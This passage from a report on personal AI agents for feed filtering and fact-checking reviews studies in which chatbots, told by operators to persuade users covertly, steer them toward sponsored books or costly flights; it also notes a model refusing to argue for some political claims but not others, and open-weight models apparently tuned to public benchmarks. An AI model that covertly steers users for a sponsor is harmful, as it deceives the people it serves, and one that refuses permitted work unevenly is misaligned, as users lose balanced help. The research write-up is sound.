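| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listing sponsored books first, in neutral language | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The labels made no statistically significant difference. This casts doubt on agents that rely on adding labels, and it fits Klenk's view that people can be manipulated by methods they know about. Without labels, only 22.3% of the people the chatbot was openly steering reported any bias.

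Salvi and colleagues sorted the persuasive techniques in the chatbot transcripts into eleven kinds, six that promote a book and five that make one less appealing. The chatbots used superlatives for nearly all the sponsored books, but superlatives didn't predict who would choose one. The strongest predictors were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. These are correlations, because the models chose their own techniques in each conversation, but they suggest that a filter could delete all praise for the sponsored book and leave much of the steering in place.

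The signal in this case is unequal treatment. When the chatbot was told to persuade, its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The researchers could measure this because they had assigned sponsorship at random and averaged over hundreds of conversations. A user's agent sees only one conversation, in which a book may get the longest description because it is the most suitable.

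Changing the question may be easier than detecting bias in the answer. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) tested ten open-weight models as travel assistants whose operator had sponsorship deals with certain airlines. The sponsored flight cost about twice as much as the other option, which had a similar schedule. The models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table.

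An agent could automatically add the request for a comparison table. The request probably works because a table puts both prices side by side, so it would not help if the operator left out the cheaper flight. A comparison also does not help much when the whole category is bad for the user. In another test, the same ten models promoted payday lenders to a person in financial distress in 958 of 1,000 trials.

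### Manipulation that nobody paid for

A post designed to make readers hate a group of strangers may have no sponsor or product and may not require a label. The agent then has only the words, the pictures and what it knows about the context. It can sometimes test for a specific trick. For example, if a shop's countdown clock restarts when the agent reloads the page, the deadline was fake, but the agent has no similar test for most content that stirs up political anger.

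The main benchmarks for detecting manipulation use conversations, and the early results were poor. *MentalManip* (Wang et al., 2024) tested models on 899 film dialogues that human annotators had agreed were not manipulative. GPT-4 Turbo classified 312 of them as manipulative. Llama-2-7B, a model small enough for a home computer, did so for 895, which makes it useless as a filter. One reason for the errors was that the larger models tended to confuse swearing and nastiness with manipulation. A filter with this fault would remove the sister's furious post about the hospital.

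GPT-4o's results on the same dataset look better than they are. *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* (2024) reports 73.9% accuracy with a plain prompt and 77.8% with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. But the published figures imply that about 69% of the test dialogues were manipulative, so always answering "manipulative" would have scored almost as well as the plain prompt. The test also excluded dialogues on which the three annotators disagreed, which are presumably the ones users would most want help with.

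These models are now old and newer ones should do better, but results from 2025 are mixed. Khanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-PERCEPT*, found that models often still struggled to recognise 11 types of manipulation in conversations among several people. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) reports training small models that approached or beat large ones, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to run the filter at home. It still recommends using such systems to support a person's decision, under human oversight. Good scores on these dialogues may not carry over to a feed, because a film character undermining another's confidence is very different from a politician's post.

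Even with more capable models, people will still disagree about what counts as manipulation. Maier and colleagues cite earlier work in which agreement between the best language-model judge and human raters was about 0.65 to 0.70 on factual questions, where 1 is perfect agreement, and below 0.20 on more interpretive ones. This supports Barnhill's advice to name the objectionable feature and avoid the word "manipulation". The agent and its user are more likely to agree on whether a post threatens the reader with a deadline than on whether it's manipulative, because the first question is much closer to a factual one.

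### Imbue's detector for AI-written posts

Many users of Bouncer, the filter described in the previous section, chose another target, AI-written posts, and typed phrases such as "AI slop" and "AI written". Bouncer passed these to a general language model like any other phrase, and the model did badly. Imbue's *Bouncer 2.0* (2026) reports that prompted models are barely better than chance at recognising AI text, and that small ones are especially weak. Prompted models catch posts with well-known features of AI prose, such as frequent dashes, and wrongly flag people who write that way.

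In July 2026 Imbue released a detector trained only to identify AI-generated and AI-edited writing. The company collected 28,000 human-written texts from sources including reviews, Reddit, news articles and Twitter. It then had three commercial models edit those texts, with instructions such as "Make this more concise", and write new texts on similar subjects. The resulting dataset had equal amounts of human, AI-edited and AI-generated writing.

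The detector runs the post through a language model once and takes the list of numbers that the model has computed at the last token, which it would normally use to predict the next token. A small added component turns these numbers into a verdict, so the model doesn't have to write one. On iPhones, the detector shares Gemma 4 E2B, the model that Bouncer already uses there for ordinary filtering, and adds a 10-megabyte adjustment that it switches on only for this task.

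| Version | Human or AI | Human, AI-edited or AI |
|---|---|---|
| On Imbue's servers (Qwen 3 4B) | 99.8% | 91.7% |
| On the phone (Gemma 4 E2B) | 99.6% | 88.2% |

The phone version takes about 120 milliseconds to process a typical post on an iPhone 18, so someone who scrolls past 500 posts a day would need a minute of computation. Heineking and colleagues worried that smartphones might not be able to run their better advert classifiers, but ModernBERT is far smaller than Gemma 4 E2B. Size should not be the obstacle, at least on the newest phones.

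The accuracy figures come from Imbue's own test set, which it built the same way as the training data. On RAID, a public benchmark with text from models the detector had never seen, the server version scored 96.4% and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human texts. Imbue gives no RAID figures for the phone version.

Most of the server version's misclassifications involved AI-edited text, which is likely to be a common kind of post. A prompted model does even worse on it. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (2026) took human writing through eight stages of AI editing, and a Claude Haiku model's accuracy on news articles fell from 91.9% for the originals to 27.3% at the last stage. The task is difficult partly because there is no natural point at which an edited text stops being its author's. A user who hates AI slop may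 not mind a friend using a chatbot to fix spelling.

Even a perfect detector of AI text would be poor at detecting manipulation. The fitness coach made the protein-powder video without AI, and people write plenty of enraging posts without it too. The sister might have used a chatbot to tidy up her post about the hospital, and a filter for AI text could then hide it. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, models told only to list sponsored books first described sponsored and other books in almost the same language. The same models steered heavily when told to persuade. All of it was AI text, and the difference lay in the instructions, which a detector of AI writing doesn't look for.

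### Has the advantage moved to the filter?

Storey and colleagues questioned the common assumption that the contest between publishers and ad blockers would never end. They thought that law and technology together could settle it, and that their own blockers had a built-in advantage because software can learn to recognise any advert that people can recognise.

Two years later, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues challenged this idea in *AdVersarial* (2019). They tested seven detectors, including ones that classify adverts by appearance, and fooled all of them with altered adverts, labels or ordinary content that looked nearly the same to a person. In one demonstration, a user's altered post made the blocker remove another user's innocent post. Their general argument still applies. An advertiser can obtain a copy of the blocker, test changes against it in private, and publish only what gets through.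 The blocker has to respond immediately to whatever arrives, without hiding too much other content.

Open-weight detectors are easier for advertisers to evade, since they can download the same model that the user runs. User-written filters may make evasion a little harder, because an advert that gets past one person's instructions might not get past another's. That protection is weaker if most people keep the default model and the suggested phrases.

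Language models have made filters harder to evade. Older image detectors responded to patterns that an advertiser could disturb without changing what a person saw. A language model can respond to the sales message itself, which the advertiser has to keep. Hiding that message made it less effective in the book experiment, where the chatbot persuaded fewer people to choose sponsored books when told to avoid notice. But those books still did far better than in ordinary search, so an advertiser facing a good filter would still have strong reason to hide the message.

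ModernBERT's results are the best evidence in favour of filters. However, the simulated advertisers in that study chose their styles by hand and did not use the detector's results to improve their adverts. Real advertisers could generate thousands of versions and keep the ones the detector does not flag. The study also shows that detectors become less effective over time, even when nobody is trying to evade them. In 17 of 28 comparisons, adverts by newer models were significantly harder to detect than the same adverts by older ones. Somebody would have to keep collecting new examples and retraining the detector, much as volunteers now update the address lists.

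The defender has the advantage against adverts with a label or a separate format, which currently include ChatGPT's. For adverts written into an answer, that advantage is plausible but untested against a determined opponent. The defender does not have the advantage against undisclosed sponsorship, so an advertiser who can't get past the filter can pay a fitness coach to promote a product without disclosing the payment. This is illegal in many countries, and enforcing the law would probably reduce it more than a better classifier would.

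## Can it fact-check opinion media?

An agent often cannot tell from a post whether somebody paid for it. It has a better chance of checking the post's factual claims, because it can usually look for evidence outside the post. Political podcasts, talk shows and opinion columns are still hard to fact-check, because much of their content is opinion and some of their most misleading sentences are true.

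### One paragraph of commentary, step by step

Suppose the host of the political podcast in the opening example says:

> "Violent crime has doubled under this mayor. Last Monday a judge let a man out on bail, and by Wednesday a woman was in hospital with stab wounds. Does the mayor care? Oh, she cares so much. Re-elect her and there won't be a police officer left by spring."

A fact-checking agent would work through this in six steps, and errors can enter at each of them.

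1. The agent transcribes the audio. Speech recognition can mishear a name or turn "fifteen" into "fifty", and the transcript loses the host's tone. In print, "she cares so much" looks like praise. Chun, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses*, cite research showing that people often take sarcasm literally when they can't hear it.
2. It splits the transcript into claims that make sense on their own. "This mayor" becomes a name and "under" becomes a pair of dates. If the agent gets the dates wrong, it will compare the wrong years however well it does the rest.
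3. It separates claims it can check from opinions and forecasts. It can check the crime figures, the bail decision and the stabbing. Whether the mayor cares is an opinion, and the disappearance of the police is a forecast. The agent may skip a factual claim as rhetoric or give a verdict on an opinion. Ullrich and Drchal (2025), in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, use a prompt that mentions matters of opinion but offers the model four verdicts, none of which fits an opinion. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe their company's checker, which lists opinions and forecasts without scoring them. That seems the better design.
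4. It searches for evidence. In the system that Putta, Devasier and Li (2025), in *ClaimCheck*, describe, a model writes search queries, summarises each page, discards the unhelpful ones and searches again if something is missing. For the crime claim, the agent may find national figures instead of the city's, or an article that merely repeats the host.
5. It compares the claim with the evidence. Suppose police recorded 3,100 violent offences in the year before the mayor took office and 6,200 last year. The claim is correct, but a model can still misread the table, or ignore it and answer from memory.
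6. It gives a verdict with links and a level of confidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, cite research showing that a model's stated confidence is not a reliable signal. They also asked one model for the same verdict five times, shuffling the evidence each time, and all five answers agreed on only 200 of 300 claims. An agent could show its user that level of agreement instead of asking the model how sure it is.

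### True statements that mislead

If the agent works correctly, it marks the claims about crime, bail and the stabbing as supported and leaves the rest unmarked. A listener could easily take this as an endorsement of the whole paragraph.

But suppose the year before the mayor took office was unusually quiet, and the city had recorded about 6,000 violent offences in each of the five years before that. Crime has then returned to its usual level. Suppose also that the man on bail had nothing to do with the stabbing. The host never said he did, but put two true sentences side by side and let the audience connect them, so a claim-by-claim check would find nothing false.

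AVeriTeC, a widely used dataset of 4,568 real claims from fact-checking organisations, has four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". Models are bad at recognising the last one. Pavlíček and colleagues gave four open-weight models 45 claims with that verdict, along with the evidence human annotators had gathered. The best model identified 7, and the others identified 1, 1 and 0.

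An agent could add missing context instead of giving a verdict. For the crime claim, it could show ten years of figures and the trend in neighbouring cities. For the bail story, it could say whether police have connected the two events. For the opinion about the mayor, it could give the strongest opposing case, which might include what she has spent on policing.

Adding missing context takes more judgement than giving a verdict. Every statistic leaves something out, and the agent has to decide which omissions would change a reasonable listener's mind. A ten-year chart is also a framing, probably the one that the mayor's press office would prefer. If the agent adds an opposing case to everything, it will make some very weak positions look respectable. It also has to add context to what its user's favourite hosts say.

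Some models also refuse to argue for certain positions. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, by prompting it to write passages supporting or criticising claims. The model refused to support some claims about Donald Trump, and its refusal rates differed between supportive and critical passages. An agent built on such a model would give its user the other side of some arguments but not others.

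The best evidence that models can add useful context comes from Community Notes, the programme in which X's users write and rate notes on misleading posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested an AI system that wrote 1,614 notes over three months, comparing them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters with different political viewpoints rated the AI notes more positively, and their tags suggested that the AI notes used more neutral language and better sources. But human contributors still decide which notes X displays, whoever wrote them, as *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) explains. A personal agent would lack this safeguard, so its bad notes would go straight to its user.

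### When the evidence is supplied

Reading evidence is easier than finding it, and small models have become good at the simplest version of reading it, deciding whether a document supports a sentence. In 2024, MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, matched GPT-4 at it.

The usual benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, scores checkers on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. Guessing scores 50. In the November 2026 standings that Hobbs and Hinson report, the best single model has 27 billion parameters and scores 79.5. A version with 9 billion, which fits on a good home computer, scores 77.8. Hobbs and Hinson's own system combines three commercial models and scores about the same as the best single model.

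Training makes a large difference to scores. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) tested general models on sets drawn from the same benchmark. On one set of news summaries, Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.5 and GPT-4o scored 71.4. A user who simply prompts an older small model will get much worse results than the standings suggest.

The averages also hide weaker results on unsupported claims and full-length articles. Two of the commercial models that Hobbs and Hinson used each accepted about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. When the source was a full-length news article, which is often the evidence for a political claim, the six highest-ranked models scored between 64 and 68.

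The test by Pavlíček and colleagues is closer to the podcast. They took 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed the human annotators' evidence with irrelevant passages, and ran models that fit on one machine. They quantized the models, storing parameters with fewer bits to save memory, and turned off reasoning, the intermediate steps that some models write before answering.

| Model | Correct verdicts, of 300 | Claims on which it took a side | Share of those it got right |
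|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% |

The smallest model got the most right because the larger ones more often answered that there was not enough evidence. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen may still be the better choice for a personal agent because, although it gives fewer verdicts, they are correct slightly more often.

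Taking a majority vote of the small model's five answers raised its score from 186 to 196. Pavlíček and colleagues also tried a more elaborate setup with an advocate, a challenger and an auditor. This setup did worse than voting when used alone, and about as well when it overrode the small model's verdict only in cases it could settle.

### When the agent has to find the evidence

Published results vary widely for small models that fact-check using the open web. About three in five claims in AVeriTeC are false, so a program that always answers "refuted" does fairly well. The table compares small models with that program.

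| Test | Model | Correct | Always answering "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence supplied, 300 claims | Qwen 3.5 9B | 62% | 35% |
| Search of archived pages, 100 claims | Qwen 3.5 9B | 50% | 66% |
| Search of archived pages, 100 other claims | Qwen 3.5 9B | 39% | 60% |
| Live Google search, 500 claims | Qwen3 4B | 76% | 61% |

The first three rows come from Pavlíček and colleagues and the last from Putta and colleagues. The same 9-billion-parameter model that read supplied evidence fairly well did worse than a constant answer when it had to work from retrieved pages. (The 300 claims include fewer false ones by design, so the rows are not directly comparable.)

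ClaimCheck's 76% is much better, and Putta and colleagues obtained it while excluding anything published after the claim, including the professional fact-check. Reasoning may partly explain the result. When they turned it off throughout the system, accuracy on 100 claims fell from 75% to 54%. But Ullrich and Drchal found almost no difference with reasoning on or off in their system, so the effect probably depends on the system's design. Using a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, didn't help ClaimCheck, which scored 76% on a sample of 100 claims.

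A correct verdict is of little use to a careful user if the sources don't support it. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested both verdicts and evidence. A verdict counted only if its evidence also passed a quality threshold, according to the runners-up's paper, *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025). Every system had to use open-weight models, run on a single graphics card with 23 gigabytes of memory, and take at most a minute per claim. Ullrich and Drchal won with a 14-billion-parameter model and a score of 33%. Their system did no better with GPT-4o in development tests, so the small model was not the limiting factor.

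Large commercial models had trouble too. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. They scored the models by F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect score. Without search, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning raised scores by 0.06 on average. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but made Google's Gemini models worse, apparently because they rarely retrieved anything useful.

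Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised the best score to 0.90. That score overstates how well the models can check claims themselves, because each summary included PolitiFact's verdict and the right summary was among the six supplied 98% of the time. The model mostly had to find the answer and copy it. GPT-4o's results with search have the same problem, since about half its responses linked to the PolitiFact article on the claim in question. These models are now old, and current ones should do better. But a claim made on a podcast this morning about one city's mayor will usually have no fact-check for any model to find.

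Human fact-checkers disagree about many posts, which limits how high an AI checker could score. On X, people ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, to check posts. *@Grok Is This True?* compared its verdicts with those of human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's verdicts matched theirs 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite newer figures of 57.9% and 59.3% from the same project, based on 188 posts. By the newer figures, Grok agrees with the fact-checkers about as often as they agree with one another.

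The way Grok cites sources is a poor model for a personal agent. Wack and Warren looked at about 30,000 of Grok's answers and found that only 30% named a source or gave a link. Most of the others mentioned unspecified reports or searches.

Evidence on speech is thinner. Chun and colleagues ran a text-only checker on 1,000 two-speaker dialogues. It scored an F1 of 0.68 given only the 15 seconds before each claim and 0.71 given the whole dialogue. Shuffling the other turns lowered both scores, so a checker should keep the conversation in order. This test used full transcripts, whereas a live checker also has to cope with speech recognition errors and people talking over each other, and can't use anything said later. *Annotation Tool and Dataset for Fact-Checking Podcasts* (2025) offers software that plays the audio while a person corrects the transcript, marks the claims worth checking and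 clears up ambiguities, all of which a personal agent would have to do by itself.

### Who controls the evidence?

A local model has no information about events after its training, so a local fact-checker needs an outside source. ClaimCheck can run on a home graphics card, at 79 seconds per claim, but it sends every search query to Google through a company called Serper. The model's inputs stay on the user's computer, but the queries disclose which claims the user doubts. Someone who checks every claim in a political podcast reveals roughly what they listen to and when.

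The agent also depends on search engines for what it reads. ClaimCheck's public demonstration uses only the top three results for each query, and Putta and colleagues warn that the system may rely on misleading pages if a search engine ranks them highly. Anyone who can get a page into those three results can influence the verdict without access to the user's computer. The search company can also change its ranking, prices or terms, and publishers can put their articles behind a paywall.

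The web searches needed for fact-checking currently cost little. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes fact-checking chatbots built on a search service that charged $7 per 1,000 searches. At that rate, the searches for a podcast with 40 checkable claims would cost 84 cents, assuming three searches per claim.

Users can reduce this dependence by keeping local copies of sources that change slowly, such as an encyclopedia, official statistics and voting records. These would be enough to check the crime claim if the city publishes its figures, but they would not help with last Wednesday's stabbing. A home computer also cannot replace the people who investigate claims, and He and colleagues note that social media companies have been moving away from human fact-checkers.

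### What a verdict does to the reader

The best-known experiment on this question had discouraging results. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS in 2024) tested 2,159 Americans on 40 political headlines. Half the headlines were true, and equal numbers favoured each party. Participants saw the headlines alone, with a check by ChatGPT 3.5, with the option to click to see that check, or with a check written by a person. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it.

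ChatGPT labeled 90% of the false headlines false. It labeled 15% of the true headlines true, 20% false and the rest uncertain. The researchers measured discernment, the percentage of true headlines that people believed minus the percentage of false ones they believed. Compulsory AI checks lowered discernment by 4.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and optional AI checks had almost no effect. Human checks raised it by 18 points.

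The harm came when ChatGPT called true headlines false, which lowered belief in them by about 13 points, and when it was unsure about false headlines, which raised belief in them by 9 points. People who chose to look at the AI checks were also more likely to believe false headlines, but they may have differed from the others to begin with.

The experiment compared human checks that were always right with ChatGPT checks that were right about half the time, so it does not show that people respond badly to AI as such. ChatGPT had no access to search, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, puts its accuracy at 52% if "unsure" counts as wrong.

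Later studies with other chatbots found clear benefits. In *@Grok Is This True?*, 1,592 Americans saw fact-checks by language models, and the accuracy of their beliefs improved about as much as in studies of professional fact-checking. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) found that people who received personalized replies moved 0.35 points towards the truth on the study's scale, compared with 0.1 in a control group.

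He and colleagues used a recent model, GPT 5.1, with live search. In two experiments, 705 Americans rated their trust in headlines from 1 to 5, questioned a chatbot about them and rated them again. The chatbots were right 80% to 91% of the time. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, chatbot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
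| True, chatbot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, chatbot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, chatbot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust about as much as a right one raised it, so the average effect depends heavily on accuracy. Using the first experiment's figures, a checker that is right about 90% of true headlines would raise trust in them by 0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.96 = 0.74 points on average. At 75% accuracy, about what the small Qwen model managed when it gave a definite verdict, the gain falls to 0.46 points. At 50% it disappears, which fits the result DeVerna and colleagues got with ChatGPT 3.5. This calculation is rough because the headlines that chatbots get wrong may be unusual.

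Answering "unverifiable" can also do harm. In the first experiment, it lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points. A cautious local model that often gives this answer could make its user more suspicious of everything, including accurate reporting. An agent should therefore say plainly when a claim is true. People often want this confirmation. Of the posts that X users asked Grok about and on which it took a side, Wack and Warren found that it judged 51% true.

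### Political slant and the choice of sources

Researchers often measure a model's politics by giving it questionnaires written for people. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) summarises this work. In one study, most of the 24 models tested gave left-of-centre answers to eleven political tests. A 2025 comparison of leading models on 2,500 political statements put all of them left of centre. But the paper also points out that these tests use abstract questions, not the tasks people give to models. A model that leans left on a questionnaire may still read a table of crime statistics correctly.

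Verdicts are better evidence but hard to interpret. *@Grok Is This True?* found that both Grok and Perplexity, a rival chatbot on X, were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Professional fact-checkers and ordinary raters show the same pattern. Either the models share a bias with these people or the posts contain more errors, and counting verdicts can't show which. A fairer test would compare how often a model rejects undisputedly true claims from each side.

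Slant can also enter through the sources. In their PolitiFact study, DeVerna and colleagues found that GPT models with search mostly cited outlets with high reliability ratings and left-leaning audiences, even with PolitiFact excluded from the count. It is unclear how much this affects the verdicts. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, the final verdicts stayed stable even though the system retrieved significantly different documents.

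A personal agent could let its user choose which sources to trust. A study by He and colleagues comes closest to testing this. They built one chatbot that searched left-leaning outlets such as *The Guardian* and *Mother Jones*, and another that searched right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart, and told each to reflect its side's principles. When participants chose between the chatbots in the second experiment, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

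The choice did surprisingly little harm. Both chatbots labelled most headlines correctly, although the right-leaning one was slightly less accurate, and both generally moved people's trust in the headlines in the right direction, whatever their politics. There was also a small argument for letting people choose, because when a true headline was politically uncomfortable for a participant, a chatbot that seemed far from their views raised their trust in the headline less than one that seemed more moderate.

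But he and colleagues told both chatbots to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, whichever outlets they searched, and a user could remove that safeguard. Someone who tells their own agent to trust only Breitbart, or only *Mother Jones*, would not have it, and the experiments don't show what would happen then. Letting users add sources while the agent always consults official records and at least one fact-checker would keep most of the benefit, but on a machine the user controls, this can only be a default that the user can change. Choosing sources also does nothing about slant that a developer or a government has trained into the model.

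## Can it run at home, and must it?

A home computer can filter a day's posts in minutes but may need hours to check a long podcast. The time depends mostly on how much memory the computer has and how fast its processor can read that memory.

### Two limits on a local model

A model's parameters have to be in memory while it runs. The space they need in gigabytes is roughly

$$\text{memory} \approx \frac{\text{parameters in billions} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

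Developers commonly release models with 16 bits per parameter. At that precision, the parameters of a 35-billion-parameter model take up 70 GB, more than any gaming graphics card holds. Quantized to 4 bits, they take up about 17.5 GB, and those of a 122-billion-parameter model take up about 61 GB. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, because it stores intermediate results for every token it has read.

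Speed has a different limit. To write one token, the processor has to read every parameter that the model uses for that token, and on home machines this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The limit is therefore

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes of active parameters}}$$

where memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read per second. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of the network for each token, and the parameters in use are called active. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, explain that total parameters determine how much storage a model needs, while active parameters determine how efficiently it runs.

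For example, Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory and can read it at up to 1,792 GB a second, according to CodeSOTA's *RTX 5090* (2026). At 4 bits per parameter, a 35-billion-parameter model that used all its parameters for every token could write at most about 100 tokens a second on this card. If the model used only 3 billion of them per token, or 1.5 GB, the limit would be almost 1,200. Real speeds are often far lower because the processor has other work to do for each token.

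### Buterin's measurements

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried to build an AI setup that depends on no outside company. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (Buterin, 2026) reports how many tokens per second two open-weight Qwen models generated on three machines.

| Machine | Memory for the model | 35 billion parameters | 122 billion parameters |
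|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with an Nvidia 5090 | 24 GB | 90 | Does not fit |
| Laptop with an AMD Ryzen AI Max Pro | 128 GB, shared with the rest of the system | 51 | 18 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop machine | 128 GB, shared with the rest of the system | 60 | 22 |

These results fit the two formulas. The larger model needs about 61 GB, so it cannot run on a 24 GB card. The smaller model has about 3 billion active parameters, compared with about 10 billion for the larger one, and ran a little under three times as fast. Even the smaller model barely fit on the Nvidia laptop, where the popular program Ollama could not load it but llama-server could.

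Buterin finds anything below 50 tokens a second too annoying to use and considers 90 ideal. By that standard, the larger model is too slow for conversation on either machine that can hold it. But the standard matters less for tasks like checking a podcast, because the user doesn't have to watch the agent work.

He finds that laptops much weaker than his, and even phones, already do well at what he calls "bounded" tasks, such as transcription, summarisation, translation and correcting grammar. But he says local models are far from good enough for much of his programming and intellectual work. The 35-billion-parameter model wrote a working game of Snake on the first attempt but failed repeatedly at an unusual piece of cryptographic code, which Claude then got right the first time. It also gave the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back as 312.5 km, about a ninth of the real figure.

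These are one expert's impressions, but they are useful for judging a personal agent. Deciding whether a post is meant to sell something is a bounded task. Fact-checking is only partly bounded. Comparing a claim with a document is much like summarising the document, but deciding what a misleading paragraph leaves out is closer to the intellectual work the expert sends elsewhere.

### Two workloads

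Imbue's detector for AI-written posts needs the least computation. It checks 500 posts a minute on a recent iPhone because it doesn't generate text.

A general filter usually writes a category and a short reason. If these come to 30 tokens a post, 500 posts need 15,000 tokens, or just under three minutes at 90 tokens a second. A reasoning model that writes 500 tokens before each decision would need 46 minutes for the same posts. That is more than five seconds a post, and the user may have scrolled past by then. It would make sense to save reasoning for the few posts that a quicker check leaves in doubt.

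Fact-checking takes much more computation. Suppose a long podcast contains 100 checkable claims, and the agent writes 2,000 tokens of search queries, notes and reasoning for each. Those 200,000 tokens would take about 37 minutes at 90 tokens a second, or about three hours at 18. Reading the evidence would add to these times. A computer reads text much faster than it writes, because it can process many input tokens together, but checking 100 claims could easily require several hundred web pages.

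ClaimCheck, the fact-checker described in the previous section, takes 79 seconds per claim with a model of only 4 billion parameters. Checking 100 claims would therefore take a little over two hours, which is fast enough for a podcast the user will play tomorrow but too slow for one playing now. ThatPrivacyGuy, a privacy advocate who hosts models at home, queues jobs so that the machines keep working overnight. An agent could also check only the ten claims that matter most to the host's argument. Generating the text for those checks would take under four minutes at 90 tokens a second.

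### What the hardware costs

The RTX 5090 had a list price of $1,999 in April 2026, according to CodeSOTA, but buyers were probably paying much more. The AI Bench (2026), a hardware review site, puts a used RTX 4090, the previous top card, at $1,800, or 50% to 60% of the cost of a 5090. That implies a price of $3,000 to $3,600 for the newer card alone.

A machine with two graphics cards that runs the 122-billion-parameter model at conversational speed cost about $8,500 in June 2026. The AI Bench calculates that the machine would take about 42 months to pay for itself compared with a $200-a-month Claude subscription, and recommends it only to people who need that model. Electricity adds little to the cost of fact-checking, since an RTX 5090 running at its full 575 watts for 37 minutes uses about a third of a kilowatt-hour.

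Few people would pay $200 a month just to filter a feed, so this comparison is too favourable to home hardware. Fees per request are more relevant. In *OpenJarvis* (2026), which tested local models as personal assistants, each query to Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $0.009. At that price, checking 500 posts a day with one query each would cost about $135 a month. But a post is probably shorter than a typical test query, and a much cheaper hosted model could do the job.

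A small filter can run on a recent phone, so people who already own one don't need to buy anything. Heavy fact-checking at home requires a computer that costs thousands of dollars, so most people who want it will have to accept long waits or use someone else's server.

### How far behind are home models?

The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on an index of AI progress. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

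Very few people can run models like these at home. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so at 4 bits its weights need about 550 GB, or 18 RTX 5090 cards, before counting working memory.

The size of the gap also depends on the test:

- Epoch AI, a research organisation, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete.
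- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap in hacking and computer security.
- *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret.

The difference between scores on public and secret tests suggests that some developers of open models tune them to well-known benchmarks. If so, open models are further behind in ordinary use than their public scores imply.

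Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to fit on a single gaming card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks. That estimate is now sixteen months old, and a more recent forecast is less optimistic. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026), an advocate of local AI, expected a model running on one RTX 5090 to match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models of mid-2026, in roughly 18 months. Home models would then be about a year and a half behind the best open models, which are themselves behind the closed ones.

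A success rate shows more directly than a lag in months how often a home model will fail. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested local models on over a million single questions, half of them from real conversations with ChatGPT. The best local model of 2025 answered 71.3% successfully, up from 23.2% for the best one of 2023. It did better on everyday chat (88.9%) than on one large set of reasoning questions (64.9%).

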